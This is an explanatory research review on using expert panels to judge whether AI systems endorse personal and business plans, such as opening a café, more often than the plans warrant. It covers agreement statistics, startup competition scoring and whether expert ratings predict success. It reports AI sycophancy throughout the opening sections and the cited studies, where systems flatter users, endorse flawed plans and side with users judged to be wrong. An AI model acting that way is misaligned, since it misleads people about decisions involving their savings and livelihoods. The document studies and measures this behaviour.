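# Expert panels as ground truth for the quality of personal and business plans

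## Why use experts to decide whether a plan is good?

A woman with a salaried job asks an AI system whether she should put her savings into a café. She describes the site, the rent and what she expects to sell, and the system tells her to go ahead. Such requests are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a large sample of conversations with the company's AI system Claude and found that people asked for advice on what they should do in roughly 6% of them. Of those requests, 26% concerned work and careers and 11% personal finance.

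Many researchers suspect that AI systems say yes to such people too often. They call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the case warrants. If the café is a good idea, though, saying yes is correct advice. Anthropic used an automatic grader that checked, among other things, whether Claude's praise was proportional to the merit of people's ideas, and it counted 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic. A grader can only apply that test if it can judge how good an idea is.

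*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates genuine agreement, in which an AI system repeats a user's true claim, from sycophantic agreement, in which it repeats a false one. The two replies can look identical, but the researchers could tell them apart because they used sums and simple facts, whose answers anyone can check. They also kept only the questions that the AI system answered correctly when no user had offered an opinion, because otherwise errors from ignorance would be counted as sycophancy.

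There is no answer key for judging a plan to open a café, but a panel of experts can serve as a substitute. Several people who know the trade read and rate the plan, and researchers combine the ratings into a panel label, "sound" or "flawed". *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a panel of roughly this kind, in which several experts scored business ideas on a shared rubric with six dimensions, such as technical validity and market size. To turn such scores into advice, someone still has to decide how low a plan can score before the planner should be advised against it.

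### What "sound" means

An endorsement is an adviser's stated or clearly implied verdict that the planner should go ahead. An adviser's endorsement rate is the share of a given set of plans that the adviser endorses, and excess endorsement is endorsement beyond what the quality of the plans warrants. A sound plan is a reasonable way to pursue the planner's goals, given what she could have known when she made it. A flawed plan contains an error serious enough that she should not go ahead without changing it. Many flawed plans can be repaired. For example, a plan to open a café on a good site, but with a ten-year lease she cannot end early, may become sound once she renegotiates the lease.

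A sound plan can fail and a flawed one can succeed, because soundness depends on what the planner could have known at the time. Decision analysts regard this as elementary, but people find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the man had lived and −0.05 when they read that he had died, although the odds were the same in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The sample was small, but experts on a panel should still label a plan without knowing how it turned out.

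Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is still legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. If the café closes within three months, an outsider may reasonably suspect that the owner overlooked something. That suspicion should fade if the outsider reads the full plan and finds nothing wrong with it.

A plan's soundness also differs from its likelihood of success and from its value to an investor. A venture with a 10% chance of returning thirty times the money invested and a 90% chance of returning nothing will probably fail. But it returns three dollars on average for every dollar invested (0.1 × 30), so an investor with enough money to back many such ventures should want it. If she puts equal stakes into twenty independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), and a single success returns thirty stakes, more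 than the twenty she invested.

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for the investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and those produced about half of the gross returns.

The founder, however, has one venture and one set of savings. Economists often describe her dislike of risk with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is two, wealth *w* has a value to her of −1/*w*, which means that halving her wealth would hurt her as much as unlimited riches would please her. Suppose she has $100,000 and puts $90,000 of it into the venture. She ends with $10,000 if it fails and $2.71 million if it succeeds. The certain sum that she would find equally attractive is

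1 / (0.9/10,000 + 0.1/2,710,000) ≈ $11,100,

far less than the $100,000 she already has. If she puts in only $5,000, the same calculation gives about $101,200, and the venture is worth a try. The business is identical in both cases, and only her stake in it has changed.

Hall and Woodward (2010) made a more elaborate calculation of this sort in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, using twenty years of actual payoffs. Founders with venture backing received an average of $5.8 million when their companies were sold or went public, but almost three-quarters received nothing. A founder with a risk aversion of two would value this prospect at barely more than zero.

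Whether a plan is good depends on the planner's goals as well as her savings. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (National Academies, 2026), a guide for transport officials, lists agreement with the facts and with the decision-maker's own values among the marks of a good decision. A woman who would happily earn less to run a café has a different plan from one who expects her café to make her rich, even if their spreadsheets match. If researchers show experts only the spreadsheet, or ask them "would you invest?", the experts are not judging whether the plan is sound for the woman who made it.

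### Two measures of excess endorsement

Suppose that a panel labels 100 plans and an AI system then advises on each of them.

| | AI system endorses | AI system does not endorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel label "flawed" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Panel label "sound" | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| All plans | 66 | 34 | 100 |

One common measure is the endorsement rate on flawed plans, which here is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The other is the overall gap, which is 26 percentage points because the AI system endorses 66% of all the plans and the panel found only 40% of them sound.

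*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of measure to test 11 AI systems on personal questions. The first corresponds to the endorsement rate on flawed plans. On 2,000 disputes in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the AI systems sided with that person 51% of the time on average. The second resembles the overall gap, but compares the AI systems with human advisers instead of a panel. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the AI systems' rate was 47% higher on average.

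The overall gap can hide errors that cancel out. An AI system that endorsed 20 of the 60 flawed plans and 20 of the 40 sound ones would have an overall rate of 40% and a gap of zero, despite endorsing a third of the flawed plans and rejecting half of the sound ones. The gap also depends on the mix of plans. If the AI system in the table judged 10 flawed plans and 90 sound ones, and still endorsed 50% of the flawed and 90% of the sound, it would endorse 86 plans where the panel would endorse 90, a gap of −4 points. The endorsement rate on flawed plans stays at 50% with either mix, but it means little unless researchers also report the rate on sound plans, because an AI system could bring it down to zero by rejecting every plan.

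### Other yardsticks

Experts are expensive, and researchers have tried other ways to find out what an adviser should have said. One is to use the verdict of a crowd. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the top comment on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Researchers can also compare the AI system with other human advisers, but these may know no more than the person asking. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised. A third option is to use the results of past plans as outcome labels, although luck affects those results too.

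Researchers can also present the same plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and see whether the advice changes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of this test, in which an AI system often gave more positive feedback on a text when the user said they had written it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a variant that attributes the same wrong answer to the user, a friend or an expert.

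This last test is attractive because it needs no quality labels. For the same reason, it cannot detect an AI system that tells everybody to open a café, even when that is a bad plan. Such a system passes because it treats users and strangers alike.

In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems without using an expert panel. They gave six systems three plans: quitting a job to write full time, quitting a job and borrowing to expand an online shop, and emigrating with no concrete plan for work or a visa. When the user expressed distress, the strength of endorsement rose from 18.6 to 31.5 on a 100-point scale, though the facts of the plan stayed the same. Measuring that rise doesn't require judging the plans, but claiming that the AI systems encouraged bad decisions does. The researchers made that judgment themselves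 by choosing cases in which they considered caution "objectively warranted". Few people would disagree about the would-be writer, who earns about $75 a month from essays and has six months of savings. It would be harder for the researchers to settle on their own whether a café with a decent site and two years of savings behind it was a good plan.

### What counts as sycophancy

Even with perfect labels, researchers would disagree about which replies to call sycophantic. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by whether the AI system responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or by subtler means such as tone and omission. Open agreement with checkable claims appeared in 44 of the papers, and open agreement with opinions and preferences, the category closest to endorsing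 a plan, appeared in 30.

They then asked 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the behaviours, was only 0.184 for a single expert. For the average of all 106 it was 0.960, because personal differences largely cancel out in a group that large. The average ratings are therefore reliable, but one researcher's ratings are a poor predictor of another's.

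The survey's details are fairly encouraging for advice about plans. The experts tended to see deference to a user's position as sycophantic whether the AI system expressed it openly (an average of 1.13) or indirectly (1.20). They were close to neutral (0.14) about indirect ways of sparing or flattering the person, including leaving out criticism that might hurt. So telling the woman to open a bad café is close to what the experts agree is sycophancy, but whether keeping quiet about her lease counts is disputed.

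The disagreement affects results. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic AI system on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least on another, ELEPHANT. SycEval measures whether an AI system gives in when a user disputes a fact. ELEPHANT, which grew out of the Reddit study, scores behaviours such as emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth itself towards sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer when the user's stance changes but the content does not. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift towards it, and a resulting loss of something such as accuracy or scrutiny.

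An AI system that endorses a bad plan for a café no matter who asks gives bad advice, but it is not sycophantic by the definition in *SWAY*. It may not be sycophantic by other definitions either, if it endorses the plan only because it knows too little about rents. Excess endorsement covers both cases, so researchers can measure it without first settling what "sycophancy" means or why the system endorsed the plan.

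Measuring how often an AI system endorses flawed plans requires trusting the panel's labels. Arithmetic shows that a user is wrong to say 18 − 12 is 5, but a panel that calls a café plan flawed is giving an opinion, which can be wrong. If ten of the 30 "flawed" plans that the AI system endorsed were in fact sound, it gave ten people good advice that the table counts as errors. If the panel passed some bad plans as sound, some of the system's 36 endorsements of plans labeled sound were uncounted mistakes.

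## How far do experts agree about the same business plan?

Two experts who read the same plan for a café may give it opposite labels, and the labels alone do not show which expert is right. Agreement does not prove that a label is right, because experts can share a mistake. But if experts seldom agree, a second small panel would often disagree with the first one's labels. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same plan the same rating, and researchers measure it in several ways.

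### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of plans to which two experts give the same label, misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two experts each read 100 café plans and call 90 flawed and 10 sound. If they agree that 82 are flawed and 2 are sound, their agreement is 84%. But two people who each picked ten "sound" plans at random would agree on about 82 of the 100 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), only two fewer than the experts who read them.

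Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the café plans, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. If each expert had called half of the plans sound, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

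In its basic form, kappa compares two raters and counts every difference alike, so that a 4 and a 5 on a seven-point scale are as bad as a 1 and a 7. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of raters, for missing ratings and for the size of a difference:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same plan, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, from any plans. For numerical scores, the disagreement is usually the squared difference. Alpha is 0 when two ratings of the same plan differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random, and negative when they differ more.

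A negative alpha can arise even when experts agree completely about which ideas are better. Suppose a strict expert gives four ideas 1, 1, 2 and 2, and a lenient one gives the same ideas 3, 3, 4 and 4. The experts rank the ideas identically, but their scores always differ by two points, so Dₒ is 4. Two scores picked at random from the eight differ by less on average, and Dₑ is 2.86. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.86 = −0.40.

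The intraclass correlation (ICC), which Ye and colleagues used in their survey of sycophancy researchers, is a ratio of variances (σ²):

ICC = σ²(plans) / (σ²(plans) + σ²(rest))

Some forms of ICC count differences in strictness between experts as disagreement, and others ignore them. When every expert rates every plan, researchers can ignore strictness because it shifts all of an expert's scores equally and doesn't change how that expert ranks the plans. The ICC for the strict and lenient experts is 1 when strictness is ignored and 0.14 when it is counted.

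An ICC also depends on how much the plans differ in merit. If experts' scores vary around each plan's merit with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the plans' merits also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the ICC is 0.50. If the same experts score a batch of finalists whose merits have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the ICC drops to 0.20, even though the experts are judging just as well.

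### Investors at startup competitions

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, obtained the records of a startup competition at an elite business school to compare investors' scores with an AI system's. From 731 plans submitted over ten cycles, they kept the 138 that described the business in text alone, at about 1,500 words each. The competition had given each plan to three to five venture capitalists or angel investors with relevant expertise. The judges scored each plan from 0% to 100% in ten categories, including the team, the financials and the market opportunity. In all, 137 judges produced 541 evaluations.

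The intraclass correlation between individual judges was 0.25, which means that only a quarter of the variation in their scores came from differences between the plans. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two judges who read the same pair of plans would agree about which was better 58% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π), compared with 50% by chance.

Csaszar and colleagues do not state which form of ICC they used, but their wording suggests that it measures the reliability of a single judge's scores. If it instead measures the reliability of the average score from the four or so judges who read each plan, the figure for a single judge would be about 0.08. Judges read just four plans each on average, too few to show whether a low score came from a weak plan or a strict judge, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in strictness.

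A larger collection of scores points to a similar level of agreement. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) analysed 67 competitions, most of them in Arizona, in which 1,054 judges rated 2,650 startups from 1 to 7 on a detailed rubric. Differences between judges of the same startup accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between startups accounted for 38%. The 38% slightly overstates agreement, because each startup had about eight scores, and averages of eight scores would differ somewhat by chance even if all the startups were equally good. Allowing for this gives an ICC of roughly 0.3.

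Gius also reports a kappa of 0.13 and contrasts it with a rule of thumb from medicine that treats anything under 0.60 as inadequate. He rounded each judge's average to a whole number before calculating kappa. Kappa in its basic form counts neighbouring scores as complete disagreement, so 0.13 probably understates how much the judges agreed. But even the ICC of 0.3 is low for a group that included investors, former founders and industry experts, all working from the same application.

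### Product ideas scored on six criteria

An overall score might hide agreement on particular points. Two experts could agree that a café has a good site and a weak menu but disagree about which matters more. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* introduces PBIG-DATA, a dataset with separate scores for six criteria. AI systems generated its 307 product ideas from patents in language processing, computer science and materials chemistry. The 27 experts who scored them had at least five years' experience in their field. The technical experts had also published research, and the business experts had worked in consulting or in developing new business.

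The rubric describes each score in words. For technical validity, for example, a 2 means building a prototype would be "challenging but possible" and a 4 means the technology could go into a finished product. Despite these descriptions, the experts agreed very little. The table gives two measures of agreement for each criterion and field, alpha and then the Jaccard overlap. A dash means the researchers did not report the overlap.

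| Criterion | Language processing | Computer science | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 / 0.45 | −0.11 / 0.48 | 0.04 / 0.45 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 / 0.50 | −0.40 / 0.33 | −0.28 / 0.42 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 / 0.71 | 0.24 / 0.33 | −0.02 / 0.46 |
| Need | −0.23 / – | 0.02 / – | 0.05 / 0.89 |
| Market size | 0.48 / – | −0.31 / – | 0.08 / 0.57 |

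The 18 alphas average 0.04, and eight of them are negative. The need and market figures are for products sold to businesses. *PBIG-DATA* (広田, 谷口 and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper in Japanese, adds figures for products sold to consumers, which are no better, at about −0.2 for need and about 0 for market size.

Experts agreed more about innovativeness than about whether a product could be built, which is surprising because innovativeness sounds like a matter of taste. 広田 and colleagues suggest that experts judge innovativeness from one overall impression, whereas judging technical validity requires checking many details of the patent and the idea. The scoring procedure may also have lowered some of the alphas, because experts stopped scoring an idea if it was too vague, and the ideas that remained were presumably more alike. That cannot be the main explanation, though, because an idea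 had to pass two such checks before anyone scored its innovativeness.

The researchers argue that the experts in their dataset agreed more about which ideas were good than about exact scores. They took the ideas each expert scored above that expert's own median, then compared these sets for pairs of experts who had at least ten ideas in common. They used the Jaccard overlap, the number of ideas in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlaps ranged from 0.33 to 0.89, and the alphas from −0.40 to 0.48.

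These two ranges can't be compared directly, because chance agreement gives an alpha of 0 but a Jaccard overlap above 0. If two experts each picked 50 of 100 ideas at random, about 25 ideas would be in both sets and 75 in at least one, an overlap of one third. The computer scientists' overlap of 0.33 on technical validity was therefore no better than chance.

If two experts each pick exactly half of the ideas, an overlap of *J* means that they put a share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of the ideas in the same half, and that their kappa is (3*J* − 1)/(1 + *J*). The median of the 14 overlaps is 0.47, which corresponds to 64% of ideas in the same half and a kappa of 0.28. The kappa is higher than the alpha in 11 of the 14 cases, so the researchers' claim mostly holds, but the improvement is much smaller than the raw overlaps suggest. In the other three cases, the kappa is lower than the alpha. For example,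 computer scientists' scores for competitive advantage had an alpha of 0.24, but their choices of the better half agreed no more than expected by chance.

This conversion is rough. The scales have only four or five steps, so many ideas tie at the median, and far fewer than half may score above it. The overlap expected by chance would then be below one third, and the experts' real agreement would be somewhat better than the conversion implies. Using each expert's own median also removes differences in strictness, which is probably one reason the overlaps look better than the alphas.

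### How many experts a label needs

Averaging several experts' scores cancels some of their differences. With an ICC of 0.25, the plans account for 0.25 of the variance in a single expert's scores and everything else for 0.75. If four experts rate each plan independently, the plans' share of the variance in the average remains 0.25, but the rest shrinks to 0.75/4, or about 0.19. The reliability of the average is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.19) = 0.57. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of experts *k* and any single-expert reliability *r*:

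R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula also accounts for Ye and colleagues' survey, in which the average of 106 researchers was highly reliable although individuals agreed little.

Researchers who want a label have to cut the average score somewhere. Suppose that they call the better half of the plans sound and the other half flawed, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. The correlation between a panel's average and the average of a very large panel is √R, and the share of plans that both panels put in the same half is

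1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π.

| Experts per plan | Reliability of the average | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 23% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 27 | 0.90 | 10% |

A label is "wrong" here if it differs from what a very large panel of the same kind would say, whether or not it is true. If investors in general underrate cafés, a thousand of them will agree on a label that is unfair to the café, and that label will still count as correct. The formula also assumes that experts err independently, so experts who talk to each other first, or who all read the same misleading summary, will seem more reliable than they are.

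The number of experts required depends heavily on the starting ICC. If the 0.25 from the startup competition describes the average of four judges, a panel of four would mislabel a third of the plans instead of 23%. For PBIG-DATA the outlook is worse. With a single-expert reliability of 0.04, the average of its alphas, researchers would need 96 experts per idea to reach 0.80. (Alpha and the ICC are close enough for numerical scores to make this a fair guide.)

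Most of the errors fall on plans near the cutoff. With four experts and an ICC of 0.25, a plan that a very large panel would put two standard deviations above the median has a 1% chance of getting the wrong label. The chance rises to 12% for a plan one standard deviation above the median and 39% for a plan a quarter of a standard deviation above. Researchers can therefore get more accurate labels by leaving out plans near the median, but they then wouldn't learn how an AI system handles those plans.

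The cutoff between "sound" and "flawed" plans affects how reliable each label is. With the cutoff at the median, four experts get 23% of the "sound" labels and 23% of the "flawed" labels wrong. If researchers call only the best fifth of plans sound, about 39% of the "sound" labels are wrong, but only about 10% of the "flawed" labels are. A researcher who mainly wants to know how often an AI system endorses flawed plans might accept the less reliable "sound" labels.

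### What the disagreement means

The calculation treats all disagreement as noise that a bigger panel would average away. Some of it clearly is noise, because an expert may misread a plan, be tired, or have to guess at something the planner left out. Gius found that disagreement about the same startup fell by around 20% in later rounds of a competition, after founders had received feedback and could submit clearer material. It fell by as much when a completely new set of judges took over, so the judges were probably not just learning each other's opinions.

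Experts disagree partly because some judges favour founders who are similar to them. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied the internal records of a large American accelerator, a programme that funds and trains young companies. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or former school gave the same startup first-stage scores 8–11% higher than other judges did. Their scores also predicted the startup's performance less accurately.

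Experts who differ in strictness can still each be consistent. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges* tests for this consistency indirectly. The researchers showed AI systems up to nine past scores, either from a particular expert or from that expert's colleagues, and asked them to predict the score that expert would give a new idea. If an expert's scores were random, the expert's own past scores would be no more useful for the prediction than anyone else's.

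AI systems generally predicted an expert's scores better from that expert's own earlier scores than from colleagues' scores. For instance, one expert scored an idea for customising the screens of a medical records system 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. An AI system given this expert's earlier scores also gave the idea 2, while one given the colleagues' scores gave it 4. Both systems described the idea as a plausible extension of existing technology and differed only in how much credit that deserved.

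Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. The researchers also checked how well the AI systems picked out the ideas that an expert scored above their own median, a measure that depends little on how strict the expert is overall. With nine examples, the overlap for technical validity was 0.71 when the examples came from the expert's own past scores and 0.59 when they came from colleagues' scores. The expert's own scores worked better on every criterion except innovativeness, one of six, on which the experts already agreed most. So the experts seem to have had somewhat different ideas of what makes a product good. A very large panel would average these ideas into a standard that none of its members may hold.

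The minority may also sometimes be right. Gius's main finding is that, among startups with the same average score, those that judges disagreed about more did better. He measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the judges' scores. Startups with disagreement 20% above the average later raised a third more funding and were 2.5% more likely to have at least $1 million in yearly revenue. They were no more likely to close. Gius (2025) reaches the same conclusion in the version published in *Strategy Science*.

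His explanation is that rivals will copy an idea if everybody can see its value, so an idea that gives its founder a lasting advantage should have both supporters and critics. His example is Airbnb, which one prominent investor turned down because he could not see air mattresses as the next hotel rooms. Gius tested the argument by measuring how much each startup's description differed from all the others. Among the less distinctive half, disagreement no longer predicted revenue, the chance of a sale or stock market listing, or a startup's ranking on the business database Crunchbase, but it still predicted funding. Gius suggests this is because many venture capital firms will back a startup if a single partner is keen on it, whatever the reason for the others' doubts.

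This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Gius could match only 1,060 of the 2,650 startups to Crunchbase and 742 to PitchBook, a similar database. His figure for the chance of a sale or listing is mostly PitchBook's forecast, because few of the startups had been sold or listed.

Fitzgerald and Ray's accelerator offers a partial check on Gius's claims. A median of nine judges scored each startup separately before any interview. If the firm had screened applicants by their lowest score, almost half of the companies it funded might never have reached an interview. That fits Gius's view that a panel should not let its harshest member decide. But when Fitzgerald and Ray compared ways of combining the scores, consensus picked better companies on average. Letting a single champion decide may have been better at catching the rare huge successes, but the results varied much more. That extra variability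 is hard to reconcile with Gius's claim that disagreement is unrelated to risk.

If Gius is right, majority voting discards useful information. Suppose five experts score two plans from 1 to 7, and a score of 4 or more counts as a vote for "sound".

| | Scores | Average | Votes for "sound" | Panel label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.4 | 5 of 5 | sound |
| Plan B | 7, 7, 3, 3, 2 | 4.4 | 2 of 5 | flawed |

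The two plans have the same average score, but most of the experts reject plan B. According to Gius's evidence, plan B has the better prospects if it is an unusual idea. If the majority verdict is used as the label, an AI system that endorses plan B will be marked wrong. Labelling by the average score would treat the two plans alike, which is fairer to plan B but still ignores the disagreement.

Few café plans are unusual in this sense. Gius's startups were young technology companies, and disagreement about the more ordinary ones predicted little except funding. A plan with a better chance of a big success can still be unsound for a founder who would lose her savings if it failed. When experts split three to two over a café plan, most likely the plan is borderline or some of them misjudged it. Researchers should give a label from a split panel less weight than a unanimous one, which they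 can do only if they keep the individual scores.

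## Do the plans that experts favour succeed, and do experts know when they are wrong?

Panel labels are valid if they match the quality of the plans. They can be reliable without being valid, because experts who share a mistake can agree on the wrong labels.

Researchers usually test the validity of experts' scores by recording them, waiting some years, and checking whether the businesses that the experts preferred did better. Luck decides some of the results, but if the scores are informative, the preferred businesses should do better on average over hundreds of plans.

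Unreliable scores make the link between a plan's merit and its results look weaker than it is. If a score has reliability *r*, its correlation with results is at most √*r* times the correlation between the plans' real merit and results. For the investors at the business school competition, *r* was about 0.25, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as at most about 0.15.

### Twenty judges in Nigeria

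The largest test comes from YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition that gave winners grants averaging almost $50,000 to start or expand a business. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the judges' scores with how the firms were doing three years later. The competition drew 23,844 applications in 2011. A first screening kept 6,000 applicants, and 4,517 of them submitted full business plans, which averaged 13,000 words plus spreadsheets.

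Twenty judges who knew Nigerian business scored the plans, after practising on sample plans and receiving feedback. The plans had no names on them, and the judges spent 30 to 45 minutes scoring each one on ten criteria, including the market, the finances and the owner's management skills. The organisers told them to look for firms that would succeed, not those that most needed a grant.

McKenzie and Sansone followed about 2,500 of these applicants and obtained results for 2,128. They analysed winners and non-winners separately, because a grant of $50,000 helps a firm whatever the quality of its plan. Among the non-winners, firms with higher scores were no more likely to survive and had no more employees, sales or profits. The estimated relationships were all slightly negative, though none was statistically significant. Among the winners, scores were unrelated to survival, sales and profits.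 Winners with higher scores employed somewhat more people, but the scores explained only about 2% of the variation in employment, and the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the size of the grant.

The firms differed enough to tell apart. Among the non-winners, a firm at the 90th percentile for size had 13 times as many workers as one at the 10th. Noise in the scores is not enough to explain the result either, because with more than 1,050 firms in each group, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.15.

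The firms' outcomes were partly predictable. About 59% of the non-winners in a test sample were running a business after three years, so always forecasting "yes" would have been right 59% of the time. Forecasts based on the judges' scores did no better, but forecasts based on a short reasoning test, in which the owner completed 12 visual patterns, were right 67% of the time. This suggests that part of what decides a firm's future is not in its plan. It does not show that the judges misread the plans, because they never saw the test results.

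One of the ten marks gave a similar result. Among the non-winners, the mark for "ability to manage" predicted all four outcomes, even after the researchers corrected for testing many marks at once. It mainly predicted whether the person would have a business at all. It predicted none of the outcomes among the winners, so it would be risky to build a panel around it alone. The mark for the judges' overall impression, which left the most room for expert intuition, did not predict success in either group.

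The organisers also had a team from a British business school re-score 204 of the plans. The new average was within 0.4 points of the old one on a 100-point scale, which shows that the two teams were about equally strict, but not that they preferred the same plans. If one judge gives two plans 40 and 70 and another gives them 70 and 40, both averages are 55 even though the judges disagree about which plan is better.

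### Experts who did better

Experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had more success, although they had much less to read. MIT's Venture Mentoring Service helps students, staff and alumni who want to start companies. When someone joins, the service's staff write a short summary of the idea in a standard format and send it to the volunteer mentors, who are experienced entrepreneurs and executives and number more than 100 on average. Each mentor then decides whether to offer to work with the venture, without meeting the founders first.

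In *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) measured expert opinion of 652 ventures by the number of mentors interested in each. Of these ventures, 22.4% eventually reached the market, meaning they had regular revenue from sales. A venture that attracted one standard deviation more interest was 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so. This advantage is real but small, and detecting it took the combined opinion of a very large panel. The mentors, who offered to help with fewer than 5% of the ventures they read about, were also choosing what they wanted to spend time on, which is not quite the same as judging a plan sound.

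The published version of the research, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), covers 537 ventures and 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference, since the earlier version had more ventures in the second group of industries (384) than in the first (221).

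*Identifying Gazelles* (Fafchamps and Woodruff, 2014) describes a competition in Ghana for small firms with two to 20 employees. Panels of three or four consultants and business owners read a plan of six to eight pages, then heard the owner present it for 15 minutes and asked questions for another 15. The researchers measured growth over the next two years by combining employees, sales, profits and investment. Among the 140 owners who presented, those who scored one standard deviation higher with the panel had firms that grew 0.16 standard deviations more on average.

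Fafchamps and Woodruff had also surveyed the owners beforehand. A measure of ability, built from schooling and short tests of reasoning, memory, arithmetic and financial knowledge, predicted growth about as well as the panels did. Adding the panels' scores to the survey measures explained a further 1.6 percentage points of the variation in growth, which suggests that the panels noticed a little that the survey missed.

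The panels were mainly good at spotting weak firms. Their scores still predicted growth when the highest-rated quarter of firms was left out, but not when the lowest-rated quarter was. These reduced samples were small, but the result is mildly good news for anyone who wants to use a panel to find flawed plans.

The most favourable results for experts come from Canada, where inventors could pay a non-profit centre to assess their ideas. An analyst spent five to seven hours marking each idea on 37 points, such as legality, production cost and expected profit, then discussed it with colleagues and gave it an overall rating from A to E. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compares these ratings with telephone surveys in which inventors reported whether they had ever sold the product.

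| Rating | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go forward, needs more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go forward, modest returns likely | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful, not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the first period, ideas that reached the market usually had better ratings than ideas that did not. If A, B and C count as predictions of success, the analysts were right about 78.9% of the ideas. That figure alone is misleading, for the same reason that percentage agreement is. Only 60 of the 559 ideas reached the market, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right 89.3% of the time without identifying any of the successes. A fairer test is to compare the ratings of one idea that reached the market and one that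 did not. The successful idea had the better rating 81% of the time, counting ties as half.

The analysts' ratings look much worse in the second period. Åstebro and Koehler describe the analysts as still accurate, with 81.1% of predictions correct, but predicting failure every time would have been correct 91% of the time. When one success and one failure were paired at random, the success had the better rating only 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The analysts gave an A, B or C to 45 of the 60 successes in the first period, but to only 14 of the 40 in the second. By then they were giving four ideas in five a D, so that rating did little to separate good ideas from bad ones.

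Astebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, found that a rule that counts an idea's good and bad features separately could reproduce most of the Canadian analysts' correct forecasts. It correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes for later ideas that the researchers had not used to build it. That percentage needs the same caution as the others, because few of these inventions reach the market.

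### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, but the strength of each link can be put roughly on a common scale.

| Experts | What they saw | Result measured | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | long plans without names | survival, jobs, sales, profits | about 0 |
| MIT | short summaries | regular sales | 0.09 |
| Ghana | short plans and presentations | growth | 0.16 |
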